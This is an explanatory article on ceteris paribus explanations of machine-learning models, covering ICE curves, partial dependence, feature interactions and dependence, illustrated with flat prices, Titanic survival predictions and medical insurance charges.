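# The ceteris paribus assumption in explaining models: changing one or two features while the others stay fixed

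## What it means to hold the other features fixed

*Ceteris paribus* is Latin for "other things being equal". To find out how a trained machine-learning model uses one of its inputs, an analyst changes that input, leaves the others as they were, and compares the two predictions. The analyst only needs to be able to run the model, not to see its internals. The weakness of this procedure is that the inputs usually describe one thing, such as a patient, a flat or a loan applicant, whose properties rarely vary one at a time.

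For this purpose a trained model is a function f. It takes a list of numbers or categories, its features, and returns a prediction. One complete set of feature values is a row, as in a spreadsheet. To ask about a single feature, split the row into the value z of that feature and everything else, written r. The basic comparison is then

f(z′, r) − f(z, r)

Suppose a model prices flats from their floor area and number of rooms. It predicts 210,000 euros for a two-room flat of 50 square metres and 240,000 euros for the same flat with 60 square metres. The difference of 30,000 euros is the model's response to ten extra square metres in that flat. Repeating the comparison over a range of areas gives a ceteris paribus curve. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a textbook chapter on the method, defines the curve as the prediction for one row with feature j set to z, for each z in turn, so computing it requires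 only a model, a row and a feature.

### An old way of isolating a cause

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the phrase from Cicero, who gave it no technical sense, through Petrus Olivi's economic writing of 1295 to William Petty, who in 1662 was probably the first to use it in an English publication. Petty was explaining the price of corn in silver. If new mines yield two ounces for the labour that used to yield one, then corn at ten shillings is as cheap as it was before at five, ceteris paribus. (A bad harvest in the same year would spoil the comparison, hence the clause.)

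John Stuart Mill set out the reasoning in 1843 and called it the method of difference. If two cases agree in every circumstance except one, and the phenomenon occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is its cause, or a necessary part of its cause. Mill thought that such pairs seldom occur in nature, and that experiments exist largely to produce them. In one of his examples, an experimenter takes a bird from its cage and plunges it into carbonic acid gas. The bird suffocates, and almost nothing except the gas has changed. Mill acknowledged that even here the handling might have killed the bird.

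Laboratory scientists apply the same reasoning when they keep certain quantities, called control variables, constant so that they cannot affect the result. For a fixed amount of gas, for example, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. Holding the temperature constant shows that pressure rises as volume shrinks (Boyle's law), while holding the volume constant shows that pressure rises with temperature (Gay-Lussac's law).

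An economist cannot hold the rest of a market fixed, but Alfred Marshall did so on paper. He wrote of shutting disturbing causes away for a time "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, and of letting them out again as the analysis advanced. He acknowledged that narrowing a question this way makes the answer more exact but further from real life. His fish market example shows how much the answer can depend on which features are held fixed. If a cattle disease makes meat scarce and the demand for fish rises, the price of fish goes up as long as the number of trained fishermen stays fixed, which is a reasonable assumption over a year or two. If that number adjusts over a generation, the price may end up lower than it started, provided the sea does not run short of fish.

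Philosophers also use the term "ceteris paribus law" for a law with exceptions, which is a different subject, but their literature makes a useful distinction between two meanings of the clause. It can mean that the unmentioned factors stay constant or that they are absent. The model explanations described above use the first meaning, so the flat keeps its two rooms while its area changes.

A trained model is close to an ideal subject for Mill's method of difference. The analyst copies a row, changes one entry and runs the model on both versions. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, the whole difference between the two predictions is due to the changed entry. The same test on the housing market would require two flats that differ only by ten square metres, on sale on the same day to the same buyers. Mill's qualification still applies to the model, because the area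 may be only *part* of the cause, and the same ten square metres might change the prediction differently in a flat with six rooms.

### Additive models, where one curve is enough

There is a class of models for which that worry disappears. Call f additive in feature j if it splits into a piece that depends only on that feature and a piece that depends only on the rest:

f(x_j, r) = g(x_j) + h(r)

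Put this into the basic comparison and the rest cancels:

[g(z′) + h(r)] − [g(z) + h(r)] = g(z′) − g(z)

The answer doesn't depend on r, so a single curve describes the feature's whole effect on the prediction. The curve can have any shape, since g can. For example, the model of flat prices above would be additive if the price in thousands of euros were 40 + 3 × area + 10 × rooms. Ten more square metres would then add 30,000 euros to the price of any flat.

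The converse also holds. Suppose that changing z from one value to another changes f by the same amount for every r. For any fixed reference value z₀, we can write f(z, r) = f(z₀, r) + [f(z, r) − f(z₀, r)]. The first term depends only on r, and the bracket, by assumption, depends only on z. So one curve is enough exactly when f is additive.

Mill also had a version of this, which he called the composition of causes. His model case was mechanics, where a force to the north and a force to the east acting together carry a body as far north and as far east as each would have carried it alone. His counterexample was chemistry, where the properties of water are nothing like the sum of those of hydrogen and oxygen.

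Whether a model is additive also depends on the scale used for its output. In its plain form, logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up contributions to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A change that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to about 73%, but a probability of 90% only to about 96%, so its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Similarly, heating the gas by ten degrees raises the pressure twice as much in half the volume, but the logarithm of the pressure is the sum of a temperature term and a volume term.

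### Interaction and dependence

Two features interact in a model when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If the term 0.5 × area × rooms is added to the flat model, ten extra square metres are worth 40,000 euros in a two-room flat and 60,000 in a six-room flat. A curve showing the effect of area in one of these flats is therefore wrong for the other.

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) gives an extreme example, a model with two features that returns 1 if their product is positive and 0 otherwise. When the first feature changes from −1 to 1, the output goes from 0 to 1 if the second feature is positive, and from 1 to 0 if it is negative. The average output over many rows, known as partial dependence, depends on which rows are included. If the second feature is spread evenly between a negative number a and a positive number b, the average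 output with the first feature at 1 is b/(b − a), the share of the second feature's values that are positive. With a range from −1 to 1, the average is 0.5 at both settings of the first feature, which appears to have no effect. With a range from −1 to 3, the averages are 0.25 at −1 and 0.75 at 1, even though the model is the same.

Two features are dependent in the data when knowing the value of one changes what to expect of the other. Correlation is linear dependence. Area and number of rooms are dependent because larger apartments tend to have more rooms. If the analyst changes one and keeps the other fixed, the result may be an unrealistic row, a combination of values that the process behind the data never or rarely produces. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives the example of a very small apartment with an extremely large number of rooms.

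Logicians face the same difficulty with counterfactuals. On David Lewis's theory, "if A had happened, B would have" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A happens. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that this makes "if Nixon had pushed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" false when it should be true, because a world in which a tiny miracle jams the button is more like ours than a devastated one. *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2016) adds to Lewis's theory an explicit list of facts that must stay as they are. If the list includes "no miracle", the sentence comes out true.

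But if we fix *everything* the sentence leaves unmentioned, we must also fix the fact that no missile was actually launched. The model contains no world where Nixon pushes the button, no miracle occurs and no missile flies, so the sentence is true only vacuously, because there is no case left to check. By the same rule, "there would have been no holocaust" is also true.

In the logic, one can see when the set of cases is empty. But a trained model usually returns an ordinary-looking number for any row in the right format, without flagging the impossible ones. If the inputs are unlike those in the training data, the prediction is an extrapolation. An example is the predicted price of a 20-square-metre flat with eight rooms, since nobody has checked the model against the price of such a flat.

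Features can interact in the model without being dependent in the data, and vice versa, but ceteris paribus explanations are least reliable when both occur. In an additive model, unrealistic rows barely matter for describing f, because the same change to a feature shifts the output by the same amount at realistic rows. When features interact, the model's response at an unrealistic row may be unlike its response to any real case. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026), which concerns models that infer a planet's atmosphere from its spectrum, similarly concludes that changing one input at a time can work well if the features contribute independently, but works much worse where the inputs are highly correlated.

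### Three questions behind one phrase

The question "What does an extra room do to the price, other things equal?" could be about how the model's prediction changes, what is typical of flats with an extra room in the data, or what would happen if someone actually added a room. People easily confuse these questions, and the answers can differ greatly.

Go back to the additive flat model and suppose, to keep the arithmetic clean, that every flat in the records has exactly 20 square metres per room. Compare two models, with prices in thousands of euros:

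- Model A: 40 + 3 × area + 10 × rooms
- Model B: 40 + 3.5 × area

Models A and B give identical predictions for every flat in the records, because each flat has 20 square metres per room, which makes model A's 10 × rooms equal to model B's 0.5 × area. If we add one room while keeping the area fixed, model A's prediction rises by 10 and model B's doesn't change. This correctly describes how each model responds, but we couldn't have seen the difference by comparing their predictions for the recorded flats.

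Typical three-room flats are also 20 square metres larger than typical two-room flats, so their average prediction is 70 higher under both models. This difference describes how predictions vary between the two groups of flats, but it doesn't show how much each model uses the room count, which model B ignores.

Finally, suppose an owner puts up a partition wall, which gives the flat one more room but no more area. Neither 10 nor 0 nor 70 measures what buyers would then pay. Flats with more rooms may also stand in better streets, and if the model has no column for the street, its estimated effect of rooms may include the effect of the street. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* illustrates this with a model that predicts the survival of lung-cancer patients from their treatment. Changing the treatment entry shows how the prediction would change, but working out how survival itself would change requires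 a causal model.

Much of the argument over explanation methods comes from judging a method that answers one of these questions as if it were meant to answer another. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that methods that change a feature without regard to the others extrapolate to unrealistic rows when features are dependent, but still give insight into the model's mechanism. Conditional methods, which let the other features change with the one under study or draw its new value based on theirs, can avoid such rows, but they change the meaning of the result because they entangle the effects of dependent features.

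An explanation can report both a feature's direct effect on the model's output and its effect through dependent features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the two for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. In its medical example, obesity affects the output through a high heart rate, so an analyst who changed the obesity entry while holding heart rate fixed would miss that effect. The paper also gives the example of a mayor who wants to raise house prices and sets the town's least favourable features to average values, using first the overall average and then the average expected given the unchanged features. As the paper acknowledges, both versions assume that the mayor can change the features.

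Letting the other features change is called *mutatis mutandis*, "with the necessary changes made". *Optimal Transport for Counterfactual Estimation* (2023) compares this with ceteris paribus in a toy model of a treatment that affects an outcome directly and also changes other variables that affect it. If we keep only one such variable, x, the outcome is α + βx + γ for a treated person and α + βx for an untreated one, plus noise. Ceteris paribus, x stays fixed and the effect of treatment is γ. Mutatis mutandis, x changes to the value x′ that the person would have had under treatment, and the effect is γ + β(x′ − x).

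The paper finds x′ by keeping the person's relative position within the group. Say x averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 among the untreated, and 14 with a standard deviation of 3 among the treated. Someone at 12 is one standard deviation above the untreated average, so they move to 17, one standard deviation above the treated average. With γ = 5 and β = 2, the ceteris paribus effect is 5, and the mutatis mutandis effect, which includes the change in x, is 5 + 2 × 5 = 15.

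The larger number depends on the assumption that people keep their relative position when treated, and the smaller one does not. Any mutatis mutandis answer needs a similar assumption about how the other features respond, and the associations in a dataset may not provide the right one. In the sales records, for example, an extra room comes with 20 extra square metres, but making an extra room with a partition wall adds no floor area.

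## A Titanic passenger: one curve, many curves and their average

The earlier examples calculated flat prices from made-up formulas with two features. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* makes the same comparison with a model built from real records of the people aboard the Titanic. Its example passenger, Henry, is a 47-year-old man who travelled alone in first class, boarded at Cherbourg and paid 25 pounds for his ticket.

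*Datasets and models*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes the records of 2,207 people (1,317 passengers and 890 crew). The model predicts survival from seven features: class, gender, age, fare, port of embarkation, and two counts of family members aboard. For the crew, class is their kind of work, such as "deck crew", so there are seven classes in total.

The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts a row with a series of questions, such as whether the fare is above 10 pounds, and ends in a vote for or against survival. The prediction is the share of trees that vote for survival. For Henry it is 0.246, or 123 votes out of the 500 trees that the software grows by default. If we change only his class, we get these predictions:

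| Class entered for Henry | Predicted chance of survival | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (his actual class) | 0.246 | |
| Second | 0.054 | −0.192 |
| Third | 0.100 | −0.146 |
| Deck crew | 0.454 | +0.208 |
| Engineering crew | 0.096 | −0.150 |
| Restaurant staff | 0.092 | −0.154 |

(The chapter's text names restaurant staff as the largest change, but in its own printed output the largest is deck crew. The output omits the seventh class, victualling crew.)

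Henry's prediction is lowest in second class, even though *Datasets and models* reports that first- and second-class passengers had a better chance of survival. These findings are compatible because the figure for the whole class includes women and young children, who survived more often, while every row in the table describes a 47-year-old man.

### Computing the curve

Class has only a handful of possible values, so the analyst can try them all. Age and fare need a selection. *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a chapter from another textbook, gives the procedure for a numerical feature:

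1. Choose a grid of values z₁, …, z_K, usually at equal steps from the feature's minimum in the data to its maximum.
2. Make K copies of the row and write one grid value into each, leaving the other entries alone.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Plot the predictions against the grid values, join them with a line, and mark the original row with a dot.

For a categorical feature, the list of categories replaces the grid of values, and the plot uses bars or separate dots instead of a line because there are no values between categories such as second class and deck crew.

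By default, the software used for Henry places 101 evenly spaced points on the grid. That is plenty for age, which runs from 0 to 74. Fares run from 0 to 512 pounds, so the points are about 5 pounds apart, and only three of them lie below 13 pounds, the average third-class fare. The grid could easily miss a jump in the prediction between two cheap tickets. The package documentation in Quantargo's *ceteris paribus* instead describes a default grid of quantiles, which puts more points where there are more people, and an option to add the row's own value.

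### A deckhand with a ticket

The highest prediction in Henry's table is for a deckhand with a 25-pound ticket, who could not have existed. The procedure changes Henry's class to deck crew but leaves his fare as it was. According to R Documentation's *Passengers and Crew on the RMS Titanic Data*, every crew member in the data has a fare of 0, including the engineering crew and the restaurant staff. Henry also keeps Cherbourg as his port, which would have been an odd place for a deckhand to join because the ship had already sailed from Southampton when it called there.

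The high prediction still has a plausible explanation. The deck crew make up only 3% of the list, about 66 people, but they survived about as often as first-class passengers did. First class included many women, who survived more often than men, whereas the deck crew were all men. Men in the deck crew therefore survived more often than men in first class, and the forest may well have learned this pattern.

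The fare makes it hard to tell how much of the 0.454 comes from that pattern. Suppose a tree splits first on whether the fare is above 1 pound. Henry's altered row goes to the side with the paying passengers, while all the real deckhands go to the other side. If the tree then splits Henry's side by class, it has no data there on where a deckhand should go. Another tree might separate the deck crew from everyone else before it splits on fare, and in that tree the 25 pounds make no difference. The forest adds up the votes of both kinds of tree, and we can't tell from the total how many there are of each.

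This forest does return 0.454 for this input. It would make the same prediction if a clerk typed "deck crew" into Henry's record by mistake, so the number is useful for checking how sensitive the model is to such errors. But it isn't an estimate of a 47-year-old deckhand's chances. To get closer to one, the analyst would also have to set the fare to 0 and the port to Southampton, and see whether the prediction stays near 0.454. Even that prediction would describe the model, not what would have happened to Henry if he had signed on as a sailor.

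The second- and third-class rows are less strange. Average fares were 89 pounds in first class, 22 in second and 13 in third, so Henry's fare of 25 pounds was low for first class but close to normal for second, which makes the altered second-class row more typical in fare than his real first-class one.

### Two models and their age curves

The textbook also fits a logistic regression to the same records, and its prediction for Henry is 0.43, well above the forest's 0.246. A gradient boosting model and a support vector machine give 0.31 and 0.18. Curves show where in a feature's range the models' predictions differ.

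For Henry's age, the logistic regression's curve is smooth and rises substantially as age drops below 20. The forest's curve is more jagged and rises substantially only below about 13. These differences arise partly because the logistic regression has a flexible but smooth term for age, while a forest's prediction can change only in steps, at its trees' thresholds.

The shape of the forest's age curve can also vary from person to person. The logistic regression's age curve has the same shape for everybody on the log-odds scale, because its formula contains no products of features. On that scale, Henry's curve is a young woman's curve shifted up or down.

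As Henry's fare increases, the logistic regression's prediction rises slightly while the forest's falls, so the gap between them widens. Fare and class carry overlapping information, and two models can divide it between the features differently, as models A and B did for the flats.

The curves don't show which model is better. That would require comparing the predictions with outcomes that weren't used to fit the models, and *Datasets and models* fits and examines its models on the same 2,207 rows because it aims to explain how they arrive at their predictions. The disagreement between the models matters most for children. For an eight-year-old boy travelling alone in first class on a 72-pound ticket, the logistic regression predicts 0.77 and the forest 0.42.

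A curve also describes only one fitted model, not random forests in general. When the textbook fits a forest to the same data in Python, with trees at most three levels deep, the prediction for Henry is 0.30.

*Step 9. Ceteris Paribus*, a chapter of a tutorial on model development, compares four models that predict a patient's risk of death. The risk jumps above age 80 in a model made of handcrafted rules, but climbs steeply from age 60 in the models trained on data. The example patient, Steve, is 76, so the choice of model makes a large difference to his predicted risk, and a single accuracy score for each model would not have shown why.

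### From one curve to many

Henry's curve, like any passenger's, applies only to him. *pyCeterisParibus* (Kuźba, Baranowska and Biecek, 2019) shows age curves for two other people aboard, using a gradient boosting model, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the ones before. Ernest Crease was 19 and had a third-class ticket that cost 8 pounds. His predicted chance of survival is low at every age except in childhood. Elizabeth Eustis was 54 and travelled in first class, and her predicted chance is high at every age.

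The obvious remedy is to draw a curve for every row. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced this as the individual conditional expectation plot, or ICE plot. If rᵢ stands for everything in row i except the feature under study, the plot contains the n curves

CPᵢ(z) = f(z, rᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

If the model is additive in the feature, the curves are parallel. Curves with different shapes mean that the feature interacts with at least one other feature, but the shapes alone don't show which. Goldstein and colleagues therefore suggest colouring each curve by the value of a second feature.

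A plot of 2,207 curves is hard to read, and the usual summary is their average, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, had introduced twelve years earlier as partial dependence:

PD(z) = (1/n) × [f(z, r₁) + f(z, r₂) + … + f(z, rₙ)]

The average curve's value at age z is the model's mean prediction when everyone in the data is given age z and their other features stay the same. This estimates the expected value E[f(z, R)], where R is drawn from the distribution of the other features regardless of z. The value at age 5 therefore includes predictions for 60-year-olds whose age is changed to 5 but who keep their fares, cabins and spouses.

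Here is an invented example with three passengers. The predictions at each person's actual age are in bold.

| Passenger | Age 5 | Age 25 | Age 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, first class, aged 45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.90** |
| Man, first class, aged 25 | 0.60 | **0.30** | 0.20 |
| Boy, third class, aged 5 | **0.45** | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Partial dependence | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Each of the top three rows is a ceteris paribus curve, and together they form the ICE plot. The bottom row is their average, the partial dependence. At age 5, for example, the partial dependence is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.45)/3 = 0.65.

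The bold numbers go from 0.45 at age 5 to 0.30 at 25 and 0.90 at 45. They end so high because the oldest of the three people is a woman in first class, not because being older improved one's chances. Partial dependence avoids this confusion by averaging over the same three people at every age, so the mix of genders and classes can't change along the curve.

However, the average curve doesn't describe any of the three passengers. It falls by 0.25 between ages 5 and 45, while the individual curves fall by 0, 0.40 and 0.35. Three parallel curves that each fell by 0.25 could have produced the same bottom row, so we can't recover the individual curves from the average or tell from it that age makes no difference for the woman. In the two-feature example of the previous section, opposite curves could even cancel out.

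The curves of the real forest behave similarly. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, a later chapter of the textbook that introduces Henry, plots the age curves of 25 randomly chosen people. Their average drops substantially between ages 2 and 18, as most of the curves do, but the five curves at the top of the plot have quite different shapes from the average. The chapter also sorts the curves of 100 people into three clusters. The prediction drops steeply before age 18 in one cluster, declines almost in a straight line in another, and hardly changes in the third. The average curves for women and men also have different shapes, and the one for women is more stable across ages.

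Grouping curves like this is a reasonable compromise between showing one average and showing thousands of lines. If the groups are based on a known feature such as gender, the analyst already knows what the people in each group have in common, whereas after clustering the analyst still has to find out.

A fare of 0 needs the same care in the average as in Henry's case. A Titanic tutorial by ModelOriented, the group that publishes pyCeterisParibus, gives partial dependence values for a random forest. The average prediction is 0.59 with everyone's age set to 4 and 0.54 with it set to 7, which is consistent with "women and children first". For fare, the average is 0.36 with everyone's fare set to 0 and 0.31 with it set to about 6 pounds. This drop doesn't show that paying a little was worse than paying nothing. If the crew have a fare of 0 here too, the value at 0 may have more to do with how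 the data distinguish crew from passengers than with ticket prices.

### Centring the curves and choosing the range

ICE curves often start at such different heights that their shapes are hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues deal with this by choosing a reference value z* and subtracting each curve's height at that point:

f(z, rᵢ) − f(z*, rᵢ)

All the curves then pass through 0 at z* and show only the change from there. With z* at age 5, the three invented passengers have changes of 0, −0.40 and −0.35 at age 45, and the contrast between the woman and the other two is clear even though the original curves were far apart.

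Goldstein and colleagues found that plots were most readable when the reference point was the smallest or largest observed value. In their example, a random forest for home values in Boston, the centred curves for the age of the houses spread out by up to about 14% of the range of home values in the data. But there may be few rows near an extreme reference point, and an erratic prediction there shifts the entire centred curve because it is subtracted everywhere. If the curves are jumpy at the edge, a value from the middle of the data is probably safer.

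The user also has to choose the range of the plot, because the software will draw a curve across any range. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* plots fares only from 0 to 100 pounds for a closer look at Henry, although the most expensive ticket cost 512 pounds. Goldstein and colleagues add tick marks at the feature's deciles, the values that divide the data into ten equal parts, so the reader can see where the rows are.

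These marks cover one feature at a time, so they can't show whether a value is plausible for a particular row. A fare of 25 pounds was fairly common on the Titanic, but not among deckhands. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* suggests a shorter range for features that are related to others, but notes that finding this range requires a model or procedure. Checking features in pairs isn't always enough either. In the chapter's penguin example, the altered bill depth is realistic for the penguin's weight and for its species, but not for a penguin of that weight and species together.

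Partial dependence has the same problem on a larger scale because it puts each grid value into every row. scikit-learn's user guide *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* warns that this creates "absurd data points" when features are correlated.

### What a curve adds to a score

Many explanations consist of one number per feature. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, uses the Shapley values from the previous section to split a prediction into a baseline plus a contribution from each feature. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) describe it in *midr* as the most common method in practice.

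Such a score is good for showing which features account for a prediction, but it doesn't show how the prediction would change if a feature changed. If age lowers Henry's prediction, we still don't know whether it would have been higher had he been 30, or whether he would have had to be a child.

For an additive model we can see exactly what gets lost. Write the model as g(x_j) + h(r) again. If SHAP fills in missing features from the data without regard to the others, the score of feature j is

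g(x_j) − (average of g over the data)

This score is the height of the curve at one point, measured from the curve's average height. The rest of the curve affects the score only through that average. In the textbook's model of apartment prices, for example, the partial dependence on construction year is U-shaped, with the highest predictions for very old and very new buildings. Suppose for simplicity that the model is additive. An apartment built in a year where the U crosses its average height then gets a score of 0 for construction year, yet its prediction would rise if the year were further from the bottom of the U and fall if it were closer. It would be wrong to conclude from the 0 that construction year doesn't matter for this apartment.

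Unlike the curves, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. On the curves, changing Henry's age and changing his class might each raise his prediction by 0.2, but changing both won't necessarily raise it by 0.4. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* treats the two kinds of explanation as complements, which seems right.

One can also turn a curve into an importance score. *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* measures the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the actual prediction, so a feature scores high if changing it moves the prediction a lot. For Steve, age scores highest at 0.229, followed by kidney disease at 0.164 and cancer at 0.096. But the range of values is again a problem, because a large change in the prediction at values Steve could never have counts as much as one near his actual values.

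The shape of a curve can also help check a model. Biecek (2018), in *DALEX*, suggests using it to verify constraints, for example that a prediction always rises with a certain feature. Narrow, isolated peaks are another warning sign, and according to *Step 9. Ceteris Paribus* they are common in random forests.

### Current tools and their limits

Several general-purpose toolkits compute these curves, including DALEX and iml in R and scikit-learn in Python. Alibi, another Python toolkit, lets the user set the grid resolution or supply the points, and choose individual curves, their average or both (Seldon, *Source code for alibi.explainers.partial_dependence*).

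Most users keep the default settings. By default, DALEX averages the curves for 100 randomly chosen rows, so two runs on the same model can produce slightly different partial dependence curves.

Such shortcuts save computing time. A partial dependence curve over 101 grid values and all 2,207 people takes about 223,000 predictions for a single feature. In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) used a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features. With only five grid values per feature, scikit-learn's exact method took 58.5 minutes. Their own algorithm, which uses the structure of tree-based models, took 14.5 seconds on an ordinary processor.

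The faster computation makes it practical to use a better grid. Wettenstein and colleagues give the example of a fraud model that has learned to assign higher risk to users who leave their annual salary at the default of 60,000. Even a grid of 1,000 values might miss this effect, because it occurs at a single value. But a tree-based model's prediction can change only at the thresholds in its trees, so computing the curve at those points is enough. For the transaction amount in the fraud data, 66 such points reproduced the average curve exactly, including all its jumps, while 100 evenly spaced points did not. The method doesn't work for models without thresholds, and even an exact average curve can hide differences between the individual curves.

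How much one loses by describing a model with a single curve per feature is something one can measure. Asashiba and colleagues look for the sum of single-feature curves F that comes closest to the model f, and then compute

U = E[(f − F)²] / E[(f − E[f])²]

which is the share of the variation in the predictions that the curves fail to reproduce. For an additive model U is 0. For the earlier model that returns 1 when the product of its two features is positive, with both features spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, the best such sum is a constant 0.5, and U is 1. The single-feature curves then capture nothing at all, and the analyst has to look at the two features together.

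## Medical insurance charges: two features that interact

Suppose a model predicts a person's yearly medical charges, in dollars, from two features: whether the person smokes, and body-mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Its formula is

charges = 1,000 + 100 × BMI + 8,000 × smoker + 12,000 × smoker × obese

where "smoker" is 1 for people who smoke and 0 for everyone else, and "obese" is 1 for a BMI of 30 or more and 0 below that. These are the predictions at a BMI of 27 and of 32:

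| | BMI 27 | BMI 32 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-smoker | 3,700 | 4,200 | 500 |
| Smoker | 11,700 | 24,200 | 12,500 |
| Difference | 8,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |

Smoking adds 8,000 dollars at a BMI of 27 and 20,000 at a BMI of 32. The gap between these two effects, 12,000, measures the interaction. To get it directly from the four predictions, write 1 for "smoker" and for "BMI 32", and 0 for "non-smoker" and for "BMI 27":

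f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 24,200 − 11,700 − 4,200 + 3,700 = 12,000

This is the four-corner difference, and it is the same whichever feature we change first. The effect of the higher BMI is 12,500 for smokers and 500 for non-smokers, so the difference is again 12,000. "BMI changes the effect of smoking" and "smoking changes the effect of BMI" therefore describe the same property of the model.

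In an additive model, the four-corner difference is zero because each feature's contribution is added once and subtracted once. But a zero at one set of corners doesn't prove that the model is additive. In this model, BMIs of 22 and 27 give zero because both are below the threshold. The two features have no interaction only if the difference is zero for every choice of corners.

Changing one feature at a time in a single row can't reveal this interaction. For a non-smoker with a BMI of 27, switching to smoker adds 8,000 to the predicted charge and raising the BMI adds 500, for a sum of 8,500. Making both changes together adds 20,500. A finer grid of BMI values wouldn't help, because this person's BMI curve is a straight line with no jump at 30.

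### A random forest trained on insurance records

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, looked for this kind of interaction in a random forest that predicts medical charges. Oh trained the forest on 80% of a dataset of 1,338 people. On the remaining 20%, the forest accounted for about 86% of the variation in charges.

To explain the role of smoking in one person's prediction, Oh pairs that person with someone from the training data and computes four predictions:

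1. for the person as they are,
2. for the person with the other's smoking status,
3. for the other with the person's smoking status,
4. for the other as they are.

The first minus the second is the in-context effect of smoking, and the third minus the fourth is its standalone effect. The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. This is a four-corner difference that treats smoking as one feature and the rest of the record as the other. Oh repeats this with 200 people from the training data and averages the results.

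In the toy model, suppose the comparison group consists of non-smokers, half with a BMI of 27 and half with a BMI of 32. Changing them all to smokers raises the prediction by 8,000 for those with a BMI of 27 and by 20,000 for those with a BMI of 32, so the standalone effect is the average, 14,000. For a smoker with a BMI of 32, the in-context effect is 20,000 and the interaction effect is 20,000 − 14,000 = +6,000. For a smoker with a BMI of 27, the interaction effect is 8,000 − 14,000 = −6,000. Smoking still raises this second person's predicted charges, but by less than it would raise the comparison group's on average.

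The forest behaves in much the same way. Among 50 people from the test data, the interaction effect of smoking averaged +7,198 dollars for smokers with a BMI of 30 or more and −8,804 dollars for smokers below 30. The standalone effect depends only on a person's smoking status, so it is similar for every smoker, averaging about 18,800 dollars. Adding the two parts gives an in-context effect of roughly 26,000 dollars for obese smokers and 10,000 dollars for other smokers.

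The average for obese smokers comes from only seven people, so the exact amounts are unreliable. The change of sign at a BMI of 30 is more credible, partly because analysts of this dataset commonly include an interaction between obesity and smoking in their models. Even so, Oh's figures describe one forest, and Oh makes no causal claim about medical costs.

As a check, Oh flipped each person's smoking status while holding everything else fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with the in-context effect. The correlation was 0.96, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because a high correlation was to be expected. Smoking has only two values, so giving someone another person's status either flips it or changes nothing. Apart from sampling error, the in-context effect is therefore the effect of the flip multiplied by the share of people with the opposite status.

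The definition of the standalone effect matters more. In an earlier version of the work, Oh credited a feature with a standalone effect only if it alone matched the full model's accuracy. Under that definition, the standalone effect of smoking was close to zero.

To find out which feature smoking interacts with, Oh computes four-corner differences for pairs of features, holding a person's other features fixed. Over 30 people from the test data, the average size of the difference was $3,464 for BMI and smoking. The next largest averages were $899 for age and number of children and $788 for age and BMI.

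Oh also found interactions outside insurance, after training six types of model on six other datasets, including census incomes, house prices and bike rentals, and explaining ten predictions for each pairing of model and dataset. Interactions made up between 42% and 79% of the explained effect. These figures probably overstate their importance, because Oh averages the absolute sizes of the individual interaction effects but averages the standalone effects with their signs, so only the standalone effects can cancel out. Oh also notes that tree-based models, whose predictions change in steps, can show an interaction in single comparisons even for a feature that acts additively.

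The share also depends on the type of model. On records of a bank's marketing calls, it ranged from 52% for a neural network to 79% for TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. The number of features that took part in interactions depended more on the data than on the model. In data on Californian house prices, most features did, which Oh attributes to location features acting jointly.

### When opposite rules give the same number

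A four-corner difference measures how strongly two features interact, but not in what way. Oh shows this with two simple rules. Suppose an insurer bases a surcharge on smoking and high blood pressure, and each occurs in half of all customers, independently of the other. Under an OR rule, either one triggers the surcharge. Under an AND rule, the customer must have both.

Now take a customer under the OR rule who smokes and has high blood pressure, and a customer under the AND rule who smokes but has normal blood pressure. The table gives the chance of a surcharge when we know both facts about the customer, only one, or neither:

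| What we know | OR rule, both present | AND rule, only smoking present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both facts | 1 | 0 |
| Smoking only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Four-corner difference | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 in the first column and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 in the second. The other effects of smoking are also the same in both columns. Learning that the customer smokes raises the chance by 0.25 if we know nothing else, and doesn't change it if we already know the blood pressure.

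But the two customers are in opposite situations. The first pays the surcharge and would still pay it after quitting, because high blood pressure is enough. The second pays nothing, but would start paying if their blood pressure rose. The cases differ in the effect of the other feature, blood pressure. Learning the first customer's blood pressure raises the chance of a surcharge from 0.75 to 1, while learning the second customer's lowers it from 0.25 to 0.

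Oh therefore adds this quantity and gives each feature of a prediction one of six labels. Smoking is "redundant" for the first customer. For the second it is "gated", because an unmet condition blocks its effect. The other labels are "inactive", "standalone", "amplified" and "reversed".

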